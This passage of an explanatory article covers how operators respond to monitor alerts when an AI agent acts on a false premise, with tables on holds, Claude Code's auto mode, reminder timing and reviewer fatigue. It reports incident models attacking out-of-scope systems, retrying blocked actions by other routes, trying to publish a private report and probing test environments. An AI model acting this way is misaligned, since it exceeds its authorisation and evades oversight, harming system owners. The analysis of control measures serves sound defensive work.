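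A monitor usually produces a score, which the retailer has to convert into a probability. Suppose scores above 0.8 appear in 40% of false-premise runs and 0.5% of harmless ones. Such a score multiplies the odds of a real case by 80. If one session in 10,000 is a real case, the probability rises from 0.01% to about 0.8%, which is enough to hold the email. If only one session in a million is a real case, the same score gives a probability of about 0.008%, and the email should go out. The retailer won't know its base rate at first, so it should try several plausible values and see which decisions change.

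The formula also assumes that the person who receives an alert makes the right decision. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of real cases, as the testers did, each alert about an email would save about £6 on average and would no longer be worth £20. The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A lower threshold can therefore stop fewer real cases if the extra alerts make reviewers careless.

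The testers weren't working on their own projects, so the owner of a real database would probably be more careful. The type of question may matter too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for permission. The database owner is more likely to catch the mistake if the alert reads "Did you approve deleting 10,000 accounts from the production database?" than if it shows her a command and an "Allow" button.

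## Responding to an alert while legitimate work continues

If every alert shut down the retailer's agent, each false alarm would stop a whole job, and staff would soon look for a way to switch the check off. Most of the agent's work, such as merging duplicates, doesn't depend on the claim that the host is a staging copy, so the response can usually be limited to the actions that do.

### Writing the alert

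An alert should give the premise, the action that depends on it, the evidence on each side and the cheapest way to find out whether the premise is true. For the database job, it might look like this:

| Part of the alert | Content |
|---|---|
| Action on hold | Delete 10,000 abandoned accounts from the customer database |
| Premises it depends on | The host is a staging copy, and the owner has approved deletions on it |
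| Evidence for | One maintenance ticket, which contains both claims |
| Evidence against | The hosting platform lists the host as production (checked at 10:42); 37 new orders have arrived since the job began; the approval log is empty |
| Cheapest check | Ask the owner, "Did you approve deleting 10,000 accounts from the live customer database?" |
| Work that continues | Merging and flagging duplicates |
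| If nobody answers | The deletion stays on hold |

The best check is the quickest one that could change the decision. Querying the hosting platform again would take seconds but wouldn't change the decision, because the deletion needs the owner's approval on any host. If she gives approval only through the log, the empty log means she hasn't approved the deletion, and nobody needs to interrupt her to ask.

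Ordinary software should fill in the alert's evidence from the context record and the tool results. If the agent wrote the alert, it might leave out the new orders or explain them away, and a busy reader could accept the explanation.

The agent needs a shorter message, such as "The deletion did not run. This host is production and the approval log is empty. Delete nothing here until the log shows the owner's approval. Carry on merging duplicates." The instructions in it matter as much as the facts. Since its incidents, Anthropic has asked outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction would still have applied when an open connection made the claim false.

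### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | In the database job |
|---|---|---|
| Log the premise | No action depends on it yet, or a mistake would cost very little | The agent calls the host "staging" while merging duplicates |
| Correct the premise and continue | The context record contradicts it | The agent receives the host's true status before its next command |
| Hold the dependent action | The action could do lasting harm, and the premise is contradicted or unverifiable | The delete command waits |
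| Ask a person outside the conversation | No system holds the answer | Someone telephones the owner, who sometimes approves things by phone |
| Stop the run | The agent keeps trying to get round a hold, or has already harmed somebody | The agent tries to delete the same rows through a backup tool |
| Remove the premise from memory | The agent has saved it somewhere it may read again | Software marks the note "host is staging" as invalid |

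Several of these responses can apply at once. For the deletion, the retailer would correct the premise, hold the command, ask the owner and clean up the agent's notes. The thresholds calculated earlier determine which actions are worth holding.

A correction should also cover what the agent has already done. If the agent skipped a backup because "this is only staging", somebody has to run the backup now, even though the deletion never happened.

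Whoever checks with the owner must use a channel that the agent and the ticket's author can't influence. They should take her phone number from the staff directory, since a liar could put an accomplice's number in the ticket. They should record her answer in the approval log, where software can read it, rather than in the agent's notes.

Cleaning up memory means checking every place where the false premise could survive, including saved notes, compacted summaries and instructions to other agents. When Anthropic questioned the internal research model about its bias, the model offered in one reply to rewrite its notes file with the verified facts. The offer is useful, but software should check the rewritten notes against the context record, because the same model had filled the original notes with its mistaken theory.

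A false premise can gain authority when an agent delegates work. Anthropic points out that a subagent, a second agent working for the first, receives its task as if it came from the user, so the task looks fully authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the subagent starts and reviews the subagent's actions when it finishes. The retailer would also need to send its correction to any subagents.

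Stopping the run doesn't undo its effects. Mythos 5's malicious package stayed on PyPI until PyPI removed it, and the internal research model had installed a script for controlling someone else's machine. Whoever stops a run should also revoke the agent's credentials, look for anything it left running, and keep the transcript.

### What a hold costs a novelist or a tester

A novelist using the agent will rarely trigger a hold, because writing a chapter takes no action outside the conversation. If the ship's computer in her story emails the customer list and the agent tries to send a real email, the hold delays only that email, and she loses nothing she needs for the book.

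An authorised security tester may occasionally encounter an alert. Suppose an agent has twelve machines to test, and the owners of eleven have given recorded consent. The agent can attack those eleven while someone calls the owner of the twelfth. If the call takes half an hour and the agent leaves that machine until last, waiting for consent may not delay the job. A check that ended the session at the first sign of hacking would have stopped the whole job.

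A hold stops the whole job when all the remaining work depends on it. A tester with a single machine and no recorded consent can only wait, so it is better to collect consent before the job starts. Delay can also be dangerous. If an agent controlling a water system has opened one valve and needs to close another, pausing it between the two steps could cause a flood. The operator should decide in advance which state is safe if nobody answers. For a deletion, the safe state is to leave the rows in place.

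### How Claude Code's auto mode handles a block

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of this approach, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its plans. When the classifier denies an action, the command doesn't run. The agent receives the denial the way it would receive the command's result, along with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to bypass the block. After three consecutive denials, or 20 in a session, auto mode prompts the user.

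In one case inside the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next, so the report stayed private and the session continued.

Anthropic originally designed each denial to include the reason. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in most sessions now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". This gives the agent less help to get around the check, but it also doesn't correct a false premise. The retailer could return the verified fact that this is a production host without explaining how its check works.

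Some of auto mode's rules concern premises. If the user tells Claude to wait for a review before deploying software, the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude concludes that the review has happened. An equivalent rule for the retailer would stop an agent that mistook the ticket for the owner's approval.

Another rule blocks a deletion when the command gives the target as a variable and the classifier can't resolve it. The block clears if the user names the exact path or Claude repeats the command with the path written out. Claude can often clear the block itself in one step by replacing an assumption with something the classifier can check.

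Auto mode would handle the database job imperfectly. Its classifier doesn't receive tool results, so if the agent had read the ticket and the new orders through tools, the classifier would have neither. It would probably block the deletion because the user hadn't asked for one, but it would have no information showing that the host was live. Operators can attach notes to tool results for the classifier, and the retailer could use these to pass on the host's entry in the context record.

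A restriction stated in conversation can also be lost if compaction removes the message that contained it, because the classifier rereads restrictions from the transcript at each check. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks matching actions whatever the conversation contains.

When auto mode runs unattended, a denied action is blocked but the agent keeps working, even after several denials. An agent convinced that it has permission could keep looking for a way around them all night, so the retailer should add its own limit on repeated denials.

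### What the incident models did after a block

Anthropic's estimates of how many actions auto mode would have denied in the recorded incidents also show roughly how soon a user would have heard about each run. If every action has the same independent probability *p* of a denial, the average number of actions before three consecutive denials is

1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³,

and the average number before the twentieth denial is 20/*p*. The last row uses the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured on employees' sessions.

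| Run | Share of actions denied | Actions until three denials in a row | Actions until 20 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | 7 | 30 |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | 11 | 36 |
| Internal research model | 7% | about 3,100 | about 290 |
| Harmless work | 0.4% | about 16 million | 5,000 |

The limit of three separates the first two runs from harmless work extremely well, but it would almost never have triggered for the internal model. An alert in that run depended on the limit of 20. If the denials had been spread evenly, the twentieth would have come near action 290, while the model was still attacking its intended target. The user would have reviewed a legitimate action and probably approved it.

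In practice, denials aren't independent. An agent that retries a blocked action reaches three denials in a row sooner, and so does an honest agent if the classifier hasn't been told about the company's normal systems. Anthropic says this kind of missing information is the usual cause of repeated blocks.

The 7% probably reflects auto mode's instruction not to block intended CTF activity. That exception covers a kind of activity, but permission to attack depends on the target. If the exception had listed the exercise's machines, auto mode would have let the authorised attack proceed and still caught the move to a neighbouring system.

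Anthropic also ran a limited number of replays to see what each model did after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by a slightly different route and was blocked again. Its changes were simple and it didn't attack auto mode itself, so Anthropic expects that auto mode would have broadly succeeded in stopping it. However, Anthropic didn't measure how often Mythos 5 would have got through. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information, without choosing a new target. The internal model rarely tried to continue after a denial, but auto mode would have blocked so few of its actions that it may still have caused harm.

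One denial was often enough to make Opus 4.7 and the internal model change course. Protection against Mythos 5's actions depended on repeated denials, so the attack might have succeeded if a single action had gone unblocked.

### A reminder works best just before the action

The timing of a correction can matter more than its wording. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5's run from points shortly before several harmful actions and inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It varied the number of turns between the message and the action.

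| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal-model incidents. It suspects a momentum effect, in which a model keeps doing something mainly because it has already been doing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related problem. A model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during internal use, so OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and it trained the model to remember them better.

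The retailer's agent should get the correction each time it tries to delete something, because a warning in the system prompt isn't enough. If software instead repeated the reminder every fourth turn, and the deletion was equally likely to come at any of the four distances in the table, the average chance of stopping the agent would be 57.5%. Giving the reminder at each attempt would raise this to 90%, if results from one model's hacking run carry over to a database job.

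Even a reminder that works 90% of the time is too unreliable for an irreversible action. If an agent tried to delete the rows five times, and each reminder independently had a 90% chance of stopping it, there would be a 41% chance that at least one attempt went through. The reminder helps the agent return to useful work, but the software hold has to protect the customers' records. The software should also repeat the correction after each compaction, in case the summary dropped it.

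### A way to give up

An agent may hold on to a false premise because it has no acceptable way to stop. Anthropic tested this on the internal research model by changing its instructions to let it end the task with a particular command if it believed that a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model had to give a valid justification and was told that it would not be penalised.

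With the option to exit, the model quit within four turns in 100% of replays that began when it discovered that its target had shut down. In replays that began later, when it was working out whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40%. The exit was much more effective before the model had started to build a theory that would let it continue. The gap may also reflect the different situations, since a target shutting down is a clearer reason to give up than doubt about whether the internet is real.

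The exit also has to work, unlike the abort command in the Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the challenge can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't.

The retailer's agent could use the exit for one part of the job. It might report "deletion not possible without the owner's approval", receive full credit for the merges and finish. The risk is that the agent gives up whenever work becomes difficult. Anthropic reports no matching replays in which the target was available, so the retailer would have to count how often its agent abandons jobs it could have completed.

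### Monitors that end the run

Some settings justify a harsher response than auto mode's. In August 2026, Anthropic described a classifier that monitors its evaluations in real time for models that aggressively probe or try to escape their test environment, or unexpectedly gain internet access. The classifier blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for higher-risk training environments, modified so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. Outside testers must run their own monitor, supplied with the exercise's scope, and end any run that goes beyond that scope.

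Ending the task is reasonable here because stopping an evaluation wastes little beyond computing time, whereas a customer's half-finished work may be valuable. Anthropic reports that the new monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but gives no detection or false-positive rates. It built the monitors after studying those incidents, so this result doesn't show how well they would catch something new.

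According to OpenAI, its monitor for long-running agents reviews the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, and can pause the session and alert the user. If it was a false alarm, the user can let the work continue. Pausing the session is appropriate when many later steps depend on a false premise, because holding a single command would let the agent keep building on the mistake.

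Codex has a closer equivalent to auto mode. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox and gives reasons for its decisions. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. The reviewing agent can approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it, so a false claim of authorisation could mislead it too.

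Trajectory Labs tested this system against planted instructions in an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

### People who stop reading the alerts

Asking a person helps only if they still read the question. In its study of paid testers, Anthropic also compared each tester's decisions with auto mode's. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode's would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943 of 1,053.

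Developers working on their own projects also try to avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either run it with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An operator who adds prompts can therefore end up with less review.

Real sessions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

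Anthropic found that even specialist human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. At the time, new environments were arriving faster than the company could vet them. Anthropic doesn't attribute the dismissals to fatigue. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Auto mode's fallback has a weakness here because, after three denials, it passes the decision to a user who approves nearly every ordinary prompt. The retailer should therefore send the database owner very few questions. Software can first check every premise that a lookup can settle, which removes most questions about hosts and backups.

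The retailer can further reduce the number of questions by grouping alerts by premise. If the agent tries to delete accounts in forty batches, all forty depend on the same approval, so the owner only has to answer one question. Her answer should cover only that host, those rows and that day. If she declines, the software can refuse the remaining batches without asking her again.
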